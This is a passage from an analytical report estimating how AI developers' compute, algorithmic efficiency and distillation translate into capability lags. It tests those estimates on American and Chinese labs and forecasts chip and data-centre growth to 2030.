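| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | None |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.4 | None |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 |

The sources disagree partly because they measure different things. The experiments behind the lowest figure used at most 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, about 50 million times less than was used to train Grok 4, and left out reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Epoch AI's figure of 10 is meant to include everything, but it is a judgement based on evidence that Epoch AI calls "pretty shoddy".

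### Why large developers may gain more from new methods

The benefit of a better model design can also depend on how much compute a developer has. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute for the same result in their smaller training runs, and 29 times less in their larger ones. If the trend continued to the scale of 2023, it would need about 350 times less.

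One estimate puts the gains from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360-fold at 2023 scale but less than 100-fold at small scale. The move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data together accounted for 88% of the larger figure (on a logarithmic scale).

That contradicts *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which looked for this kind of effect in historical data and judged it negligible. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments test it more directly, but they were very small, and Epoch AI points out that an earlier version of that work extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude. The direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

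If these findings are right, the measured growth rate of efficiency depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Modern models seem to become 63% more efficient every year relative to the LSTM, but only because developers keep training larger ones. Their efficiency advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. In that case, a developer behind the leader could know everything the leader knows about algorithms and still not benefit until it had more chips.

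### The capability lag

These growth rates give a rough estimate of how far behind a developer with fewer chips should be. Suppose a leader trains a model with compute C, and a follower with equally good methods has C ÷ r. Each year the follower's efficiency grows by a factor of g and its compute by a factor of k. After t years its effective compute is

(C ÷ r) × (g × k)<sup>t</sup>.

The follower matches the leader's original model when this equals C, so (g × k)<sup>t</sup> = r. Taking logarithms gives

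t = ln r ÷ (ln g + ln k).

With a tenth of the leader's compute (r = 10), g = 3 and k = 3.3,

t = 2.30 ÷ (1.10 + 1.19) ≈ 1.0 year.

In this example, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, the rate *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates for the field. At that rate, misjudging the compute ratio by a factor of two changes the estimated lag by less than four months.

The right value of k depends on what is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives 2.6 for the world's compute capacity over the past year, 3 for OpenAI's spending on compute and 4 for Anthropic's. Epoch AI puts the growth in compute for frontier training runs at about 5. Trying several values shows how uncertain the lag is:

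| Efficiency growth, g | Compute growth, k | Lag with a third of the compute | Lag with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 3.3 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1.57 | 2.6 | 9 months | 20 months |
| 3 | 1 (no new chips) | 12 months | 25 months |
| 1 (no better methods) | 2.6 | 14 months | 29 months |

The last row also covers the extreme case in which a follower can use better algorithms only after it gets more compute. If the gains from better algorithms depend partly on scale, the true lag is between that row and the rows above it.

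The formula assumes that both developers start with equally good methods. If the follower's methods are twice as efficient, r falls from 10 to 5 and the lag in the main example falls from 12 months to 8. If they are half as efficient, r rises to 20 and the lag to 16 months. Mertens and colleagues found differences in efficiency between developers that were much larger than twofold, so this assumption can matter more than the chip count.

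It also takes r as the ratio of compute used in training, which can differ from the ratio of chips owned if one developer reserves a larger share of its chips for customers. And it treats progress as continuous, but a follower has no model to compare until it finishes a training run, which might take three months.

The lag stays constant only if both developers' compute grows at the same rate. Suppose the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the follower's grows 2.6-fold, and g is 3. If the follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, it is 13 months behind the leader's first model. A year later, it has a nineteenth of the leader's compute and is 17 months behind the leader's new model.

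New training methods can break the link between computing power and capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score rose nearly twice as fast from April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. A company or country that adopts such a method early could overtake a leader with more chips, at least until the leader copies it.

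### How followers make up for having less compute

A shortage of compute matters less if a follower can use what the leader has learned. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could keep up in this way. Methods that help both developers equally leave the tenfold gap unchanged, so the follower needs methods that help it more than they help the leader.

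Published research often spreads quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But leaders also read papers by their followers, who still have to run their own experiments.

Staff also carry methods between companies when they change jobs. Epoch AI expects this movement to favour the leaders, which pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. High salaries are only indirect evidence of talent, but they suggest that a company with more chips will often have stronger staff too. Some of the advantage that statistical studies attribute to compute may therefore come from better staff.

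Distillation more clearly helps followers. The follower asks a leading model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI estimates that this can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If it cut the compute needed to a third, the one-year lag in the main example would fall to about six months.

Results for smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 show where distillation works best:

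| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only about 70% as high on AIME, a harder mathematics test, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. An analyst who looked only at MATH would conclude that the follower had almost caught up.

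Distillation requires very little data by the standards of training. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The leader can limit distillation by keeping its best model private or choosing its customers. Even when it works, distillation mainly helps a follower catch up, because the follower learns from a model that already exists.

When a follower builds on a leader's work, comparisons based on ownership records become less reliable. The follower's training total leaves out the computation done on the leader's chips, so the follower can look unusually efficient when it has actually relied on the leader's compute.

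Better data can save compute as well. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports experiments in which six years of improvements to datasets made training 12 times as efficient, and improvements to model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient, well below the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give. The datasets were all public, so any developer could have used them, but the data that leading companies now buy is less widely available. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on such data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and a count of chips leaves out all of that spending.

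Finally, a developer can use more computing power each time a model answers (inference compute). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the ways to improve a finished model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training. If the same trade-off holds in reverse, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute could get similar answers by using three to ten times as much compute on each one.

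That developer could then answer only a tenth to a third as many questions with the same chips. Longer reasoning therefore weakens the link between training compute and capability, but it does much less to reduce a developer's need for chips. For models that reason at length, the total stock of chips may be a better guide to capability than the size of the largest training run.

### Whether a lead in compute lasts

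Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that a leader can stay ahead even as its capabilities spread. They write performance as

performance = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(investment)),

where f<sub>h</sub> is the amount of compute that the money buys and f<sub>a</sub> is the performance that developers get from that compute. Both improve over time, with two effects. A given performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a given budget also buys better performance, so the developer with the largest budget moves ahead again.

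Pilz and colleagues add that leaders have raised their spending faster than everyone else and may keep their best methods secret. On this view, a follower eventually reaches each level of capability, but the leader always reaches the next one first. The main exception is a task with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where software passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and further progress hardly matters.

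The *Meek Models* paper by Gundlach and colleagues reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the scaling law. It compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (2.8 a year). Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

| Years | Leader's training budget | Leader's advantage in loss |
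|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, although its budget keeps growing. Both developers are approaching the same limit of 1.7, and the leader has less and less room to improve.

In the same example, however, the follower falls further behind in time. After one year it needs another 11 months to match the leader's current model, and after ten years it needs more than nine years. The two papers are largely compatible, because Pilz and colleagues describe who reaches a capability level first, while *Meek Models* describes how much the leader's and follower's models differ at the same moment.

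Fogelson and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote *Meek Models*, later worked out the conditions under which the gap closes. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates must converge on that limit. If it has no limit, they converge only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself rises extremely slowly. Benchmark scores have a limit of 100%, but the length of task that a model can complete and the Epoch Capabilities Index have no obvious limit.

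A small difference in accuracy on single steps can become a large difference in success on long tasks. Suppose a leader has 90 times a follower's compute and an error rate of 0.5% per step, compared with the follower's 1%. They score 99.5% and 99% on a benchmark of single steps. On a task that requires 100 steps to all be correct, the leader succeeds 61% of the time and the follower 37%.

Evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models sold at a fixed low price had been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. When they compared models of a fixed size instead, the gap seemed constant or growing. They called the data inconclusive. MMLU-Pro scores also have an upper limit, so convergence on it would not show whether models are converging on longer tasks.

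They also doubt that their model applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system can go beyond imitating human text. The limit of 1.7 describes how well anyone can predict that text, so it can't be used to estimate how good a system can become at mathematics or at finding flaws in software.

A small lead can matter in competition even when both models are near a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give trading and law as examples of fields where a slightly better model may win most of the rewards. A state can translate documents with a two-year-old model, but that model may not be enough to defend its networks against a rival's newest one. A lead in compute is therefore likely to last longest in direct contests and long tasks, and to matter least where an older model is already good enough.

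## Testing the inference on companies and countries

An analyst who ranked the five leading American developers by the compute they used at the end of 2025 would have identified the three with the best models in November 2026, though in the wrong order. Ranking them by the chips they owned would have put the eventual top two last. For Chinese developers, hardware estimates suggest a much longer lag than tests of their models do.

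### Five American developers

When Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The last column below applies the lag formula to each developer's compute use, with effective compute growing tenfold a year:

| Developer | Rank by chips owned | Rank by compute used | Rank of best model | Predicted lag behind OpenAI |
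|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Joint last | 1 | 2 | None |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Joint last | 3 | 1 | 2 months |
| Meta | 2 | 4 | Below third | 3 months |
| SpaceXAI | 3 | 5 | Below third | 5 months |

A random choice of three of the five developers would be right one time in ten. The ranking by use puts seven of nine pairs of developers in the right order, leaving out the pair of Meta and SpaceXAI. The ranking by ownership puts two of eight in the right order, and does not separate OpenAI from Anthropic because both owned almost no computing power.

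Both errors in the ranking by use involve Anthropic. The formula puts Anthropic only two months behind OpenAI, and the order at the top changes about every two months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October, and that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 by 11 November. A developer can gain or lose a place by releasing a model a few weeks before or after its rivals.

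The compute estimates were also almost a year old by then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, and that Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If each company's compute grew in line with its spending, OpenAI would have 5.2 million H100e by the end of 2026 and Anthropic 4.8 million. OpenAI's lead would fall from 46% to 10%, and the predicted lag from two months to two weeks. These projections are rough because rental prices vary widely. But the lease of Colossus 1 alone gave Anthropic 280,000 H100e in May, nearly a quarter of all it used in December.

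Anthropic may also have put a larger share of its compute into research than OpenAI did. OpenAI serves about a billion users, and inference took roughly half of its compute in 2025, leaving about 870,000 H100e for research and training. Anthropic could have matched that by assigning 73% of its chips to research and training. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did, and it also had to meet fast-growing customer demand.

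Anthropic's place above DeepMind is less surprising. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, there was about a 20% chance that Anthropic already used more compute than DeepMind at the end of 2025.

Meta's position fits the amount of compute its AI laboratory used but not the number of chips it owned. Of the five companies, only Google owned more chips. Yet *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in October Meta's new model, Muse Wonder, scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the much smaller Chinese company Moonshot AI. GPT-6 Astra also scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so one score is weak evidence that Meta was using its compute badly. The estimated range for the laboratory's compute use is also so wide that the predicted lag could be anything from about a week to more than five months, and almost any result short of first place would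 have fitted.

### Large owners without a leading model

Of the five hyperscalers, which own 71% of the world's AI compute, only Google has one of the three top-ranked models.

Epoch AI's bookkeeping error over Oracle's chips implies that Oracle owned about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly as many as Meta's AI laboratory used. Oracle rents its chips to OpenAI and others and has no frontier model of its own, so an analyst who looked only at ownership would have wrongly expected it to have models about as good as Meta's.

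Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that Ergo was the best American open-weight model, but that Claude Fable 5 had reached the same score 175 days earlier. Under the lag formula, a developer with equally good methods would be 175 days behind if it had used a third of the leader's training compute.

Amazon owned enough chips to do better. Subtracting Google, Meta and Oracle from the hyperscalers' total leaves between 5 and 6 million H100e for Amazon and Microsoft. If Amazon had only a third of that, it would still have owned about as much compute as OpenAI used. But Anthropic, which later took first place, was already using more than half of the Trainium2 chips that Amazon had deployed, and so a large part of Amazon's hardware. Ergo may also not be Amazon's best model. Raschka notes that developers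 may reach these scores earlier with private models.

The Gulf states have no model in the top three. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026) reports that American chips are increasingly going into data centres in the Middle East. It also reports that US-owned data centres rent capacity to companies that serve Chinese models to customers worldwide, and that at least 16 providers based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model. Counting chips by location could therefore credit the United Arab Emirates with a chip that belongs to an American company and runs a Chinese model for a customer in Brazil.

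Chips that a Gulf state does control are better evidence of how much AI work it could run. Under the assumptions that gave 340,000 copies of DeepSeek's V4 Pro for 100,000 H100e, the owner could run about 160,000 copies of Kimi K3, the model behind K3.1 Pro, because Kimi K3 uses about twice as many active parameters per token.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most published lags are between open-weight models and closed ones. They work fairly well as a comparison between China and the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

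The choice of date matters when the lag is this short. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot's customers could use the model from 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached that score. The 52-day lag is the fairest figure for what Moonshot could do.

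Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. In cybersecurity, Lee and Barry measured the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. They published a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the newer model on breaking into simulated networks, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June.

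| Test | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, at first release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52 days |
| Artificial Analysis, on 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Developers may do better on public benchmarks because they can practise on them. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. These figures are a reason to treat 52 days as the bottom of the range, but they predate the latest Kimi models, so they do not show that K3.1 Pro is nine months behind.

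### DeepSeek's short lag

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was 9.8 months behind the closed frontier, according to the online tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*. SemiAnalysis, using other tests, found it about level with GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Raschka puts R1 only 130 days (about 4.3 months) behind. The 9.8-month and 130-day lags come from different versions of Artificial Analysis's index, so the size of the fall is approximate. But DeepSeek's stock of chips cannot have changed enough in a month to explain the fall.

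The improvement came from reinforcement learning, which took very little compute. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a cost of about $294,000 for that stage. At $2 per chip per hour, that would pay for 500 chips for about 12 days. The same paper cites estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B, but those cover whole training runs, whereas the $294,000 excludes the cost of training V3. The $294,000 is still a good measure of how little a developer with a strong base model could spend to adopt the new method.

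DeepSeek's later V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind at release, the shortest lag the tracker had recorded by mid-2026. Most of what is known about the company's chips concerns its plans. 虎嗅网's *KIMI之殇* (2026) cites reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips, and adds that manufacturing, memory and packaging still limit the supply. A registry that counted planned purchases would credit DeepSeek with far more compute than it had when it trained any of these models.

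### What Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on

华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* points out that Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips it used for Kimi K3's main training run, what type they were, how many tokens it trained on or how many chip-hours the run took. 华尔街见闻 guesses that Moonshot, like DeepSeek, had several thousand chips of the H100's generation or the equivalent.

The size of the model allows a rough check. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on the previous model, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which means about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Kimi K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. With the same number of tokens, it would have taken

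6 × 104.2 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP,

and with twice as many, 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. At 35% utilisation, 5,000 H100s could do that in two to four months. The guess of several thousand chips is therefore plausible for the main run, though not for everything else the company does.

The White House accusation against Moonshot involved a better chip, Nvidia's GB300. Michael Kratsios, the official who made the accusation, said the purpose was "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a news report, does not give the number of chips.

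Two later deals have reported sizes. According to financing documents that Bloomberg obtained, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in the Chinese city of Qingyang (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. They name the servers' owner as a company whose website describes it as a drone distributor, and say that it bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. An accurate ownership record would have listed the drone distributor, not Moonshot.

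At eight chips per server, the deal covers 256 chips, or about 580 H100e. *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, from The Information, reports that Moonshot gave up the other, larger deal, a $150 million contract for chips in Indonesia, after the United States announced its November rule on remote access. At the August 2025 long-term price, $150 million would rent about 4,300 GB300s for a year, or nearly 10,000 H100e. Moonshot was also reportedly looking to rent chips in Europe (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

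Neither deal can explain Kimi K3, which came out in July. But the deals suggest that Moonshot was negotiating for thousands of chips when the leading American developers each used over a million.

### Why the formula predicts too long a lag

The lag formula needs a ratio of compute, and there are several ways to choose one. The first two rows below compare each Chinese model with the largest known American training run of its time. The third compares the total compute that has gone to each country since 2022.

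| Comparison | Compute ratio | Predicted lag | Observed lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 | 28–120 | 17–25 months | 4 months |
| Grok 4 and Kimi K3 | 26–52 | 17–21 months | 3 months |
| United States and China | 7 | 10 months | 2–7 months |

The formula overstates the lag for the two models by a factor of four to seven. The country comparison comes closer, but partly by luck, because no developer trains a model on all of its country's chips, and Moonshot and DeepSeek each have only a small part of China's compute.

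Moonshot would have needed methods 14 to 29 times as efficient as the leader's for Kimi K3 to be only three months behind. Moonshot reports that K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, but K2 came out a year earlier, and the formula already assumes that everyone's methods improve threefold in a year. The 2.5-fold gain would only have kept Moonshot roughly level with that trend.

Distillation could explain some of the difference. Kratsios said that Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. A Moonshot representative replied that the gains came from the model's design, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). The article argues that K3.1 Pro supports Moonshot's account, because it improved after Anthropic had tightened its defences against distillation. This is weak evidence, since K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training and would keep whatever K3 had learned.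 But Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot launched K3, so Fable 5 could have contributed to the last stages of training but hardly to the main run.

If distillation cut the compute needed to a third, Moonshot would still have needed methods five to ten times as efficient as the leader's. The gap would shrink further if K3 did better on public tests than in other work. If the true lag were nine months and distillation helped by the same amount, Moonshot's methods would need to be only 1.5 to 3 times as efficient. Differences of that size between developers are common. Together, these two assumptions could explain the whole discrepancy, but both are uncertain.

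Hidden chips are a poorer explanation, at least for the main training run. K3's size is public, so extra compute would have had to go into training on more tokens. Closing a 14-fold gap would take more than 400 trillion tokens, compared with 23.8 trillion for Reflection's Beam. Moonshot could have used hidden or rented chips for experiments and reinforcement learning, which the calculation leaves out. According to K3's technical report, Moonshot created 51.2 million simulated computers for reinforcement learning and testing, which suggests heavy use but cannot be converted into FLOP.

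The American side of the ratio is uncertain too, because Anthropic does not publish the training compute of its Fable models. If they took much less compute than Grok 4, the ratio and the predicted lag would both be smaller.

### Where the shortage of chips did show

Hardware estimates were a better guide to how many customers Moonshot could serve. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the company stopped taking new subscriptions days after launching K3 because it lacked compute. After K3.1 Pro came out in October, subscribers complained that they reached their usage limits after a few complex tasks. One developer's test suggested that the old subscription had provided almost twice as much use as the new one.

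Because the weights are public, Moonshot's shortage limited its business more than the use of its models. An estimate of the worldwide use of Kimi models would have to count American-owned chips that no record connects with Moonshot.

### Hits and misses

| Case | What the hardware suggested | What happened | Link that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three US developers, by use | OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic | Right three, wrong order | Computing to capability, and an old record |
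| Top three US developers, by ownership | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | Only Google | Owner to user |
| Meta, by use | Fourth | Below third | None, but a weak test |
| Oracle | A model about as good as Meta's | No frontier model | Owner to user |
| Amazon | A leading model | Six months behind | Owner to user |
| Gulf states | Capability in line with local chips | No leading model | Location to user |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17–25 months behind | 4 months | Computing to capability |
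| Kimi K3 | 17–21 months behind | 3 months | Computing to capability |
| Moonshot's service | Little capacity | Shortages | None |
| United States and China | US ahead by 10 months | US ahead by 2–7 months | Computing to capability |

Most mismatches between who owns computing power and who uses it are due to renting, so a few cases are enough to show that ownership alone is a bad measure of who can make the best models.

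The cases provide much less evidence about how well compute use predicts a developer's rank. Epoch AI chose the five American companies because they were already among the top developers, so the test leaves out companies that used many chips and achieved little. Adding one more company can also change the result. Moonshot, for example, used far less compute than Meta but had a higher-scoring model in October. The companies are not independent either, since Anthropic runs its models on chips that belong to Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

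The Chinese cases have the opposite bias. DeepSeek and Moonshot are well known because they did better than people expected. Of the 324 open-weight models in the online tracker, only 23 beat every earlier open-weight model. Another developer with the same chips as Moonshot would usually have done worse, and the formula might have predicted its lag more accurately. For the best of many followers, the predicted lag is better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate.

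These cases support at most a rule about groups. The three developers with the top-ranked models in November 2026 had each used more than a million H100e a year earlier, by Epoch AI's central estimates. Even this rule rests on one ranking from one month. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, only three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

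## Forecasting capability from hardware records

Chip sales and construction sites show fairly well how much compute developers will have a year from now. Forecasts beyond two or three years depend mainly on growth rates and government policy. Converting compute into capability adds another error, often a larger one.

### How much notice hardware gives

A chip sold today is unlikely to affect a released model for most of a year. Epoch AI assumes that installation takes about three months. If training then takes three months, and reinforcement learning and testing take another two, a chip sold in December 2026 contributes to a model released in August 2027.

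Forecasters can look further ahead by tracking production of the memory inside the chip. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of work on a memory wafer and the finished chip. Forecasters can look further ahead still by tracking large data centres. Meta's Hyperion site first appears in Epoch AI's data in December 2024, three years before the company is due to finish it.

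| Evidence | Approximate notice before a model's release |
|---|---|
| Chips sold | 8 months |
| Memory wafers in production | 13 months |
| A very large site under construction | 2–3 years |

Orders and spending plans can support forecasts further into the future, but companies can cancel them, as Moonshot did with its $150 million contract in Indonesia. They are more useful for broad comparisons. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in a single year, while Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years. At about $18 billion a year, Alibaba would spend less than 3% of the four American companies' combined total.

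Those American plans may be hard to sustain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by the five hyperscalers was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Later projects would then depend more on borrowing, so construction records alone could make them look more certain than they are.

### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It got this figure by fitting a trend to the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. A newer Epoch AI estimate, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, covers sales since 2024 and gives growth of 2.5-fold a year.

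Both figures measure quarterly sales and differ because they cover different periods. The longer period includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold as developers rushed to buy H100s. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

The lower growth rate, 2.5-fold a year, is the better starting point for a forecast. At that rate, the world's stock of computing power would grow from about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 310 million at the end of 2028. At 3.3-fold a year, it would reach about 720 million, more than twice as much.

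Judging by memory supply, even 2.5-fold annual growth may be too high an estimate for Nvidia. Epoch AI expects the company's output to rise from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 144 million in 2028.

A single developer's computing power can grow faster than the world's, but only for a time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI used about 11% of the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025. If its computing power kept growing fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI would need every AI chip in existence before the end of 2030.

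### The largest data centre of 2030

In April 2025 Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, forecast what the world's leading AI supercomputer would look like in June 2030. Theirs is the dataset that gives China 15% of the world's computing power. They took 57 systems that had ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened between 2019 and 2025, fitted growth rates to them and extended the trends:

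| | Colossus, March 2025 | Leading system, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Speed at 16 bits, FLOP/s | 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 megawatts | 9 gigawatts |

The speed of the leading systems had grown 2.5-fold a year, because each year they used 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. The forecast for 2030 is a system equivalent to about 20 million H100s at one site.

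Epoch AI's data on large sites make it possible to check the first part of this forecast. The middle column below applies growth of 2.5-fold a year to Colossus's 200,000 H100e:

| Date | Trend, H100e | Largest site, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 0.6 million | 0.76 million (Meta Prometheus) |
| December 2026 | 1.0 million | about 1.1 million (Colossus 2) |
| Mid-2027 | 1.7 million | about 1.1 million, expected |
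| January 2028 | 2.7 million | 3.7 million, planned (Meta Hyperion) |

So far the forecast has been slightly low. The difference in May 2026 is within Epoch AI's margin of error, since it expects its estimates for the largest sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time. If Hyperion opens as planned, the largest site will then only need to roughly double each year to reach 20 million H100e by June 2030.

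Construction records can correct a forecast based only on past growth. The computing capacity of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, and extending that trend gives 2.9 million H100e for July 2027. But Epoch AI reviewed the known projects and expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year. If that is right, the trend alone overestimates the largest site's capacity by a factor of more than two and a half.

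No construction record reaches 2030, so that part of the forecast remains an extrapolation. Allowing for errors in its data, Epoch AI estimated that computing power grows between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Starting from Colossus, the low rate gives 16 million H100e in June 2030 and the high rate gives about a billion. Chip supply rules out the top of the range, since a billion is ten times Nvidia's expected output for 2028. Twenty million is far more believable, at about a fifth of that 2028 output.

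Pilz and colleagues thought power was the most likely obstacle, because no existing industrial site uses 9 gigawatts. Developers might respond by spreading one training run over several sites. The largest training run could then match the forecast even if the largest building fell short.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei, from September 2026, starts with a scarce component. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips on top of one another, and Chinese companies have only begun to produce it in quantity. In simplified form,

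Huawei's output = memory wafers × Huawei's share × usable memory per wafer × computing power per gigabyte.

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT, the main Chinese HBM producer, will increase monthly production from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

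Huawei is forecast to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. That is under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100e, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. As a rough check on Huawei's growth, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects its AI chip revenue to rise 60%, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, based on existing orders. Epoch AI's figures imply that its output of computing power will rise 66%.

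For 2028 Epoch AI forecasts about 1 million H100e, or 1% of Nvidia's output, if Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM. The gap has two parts:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
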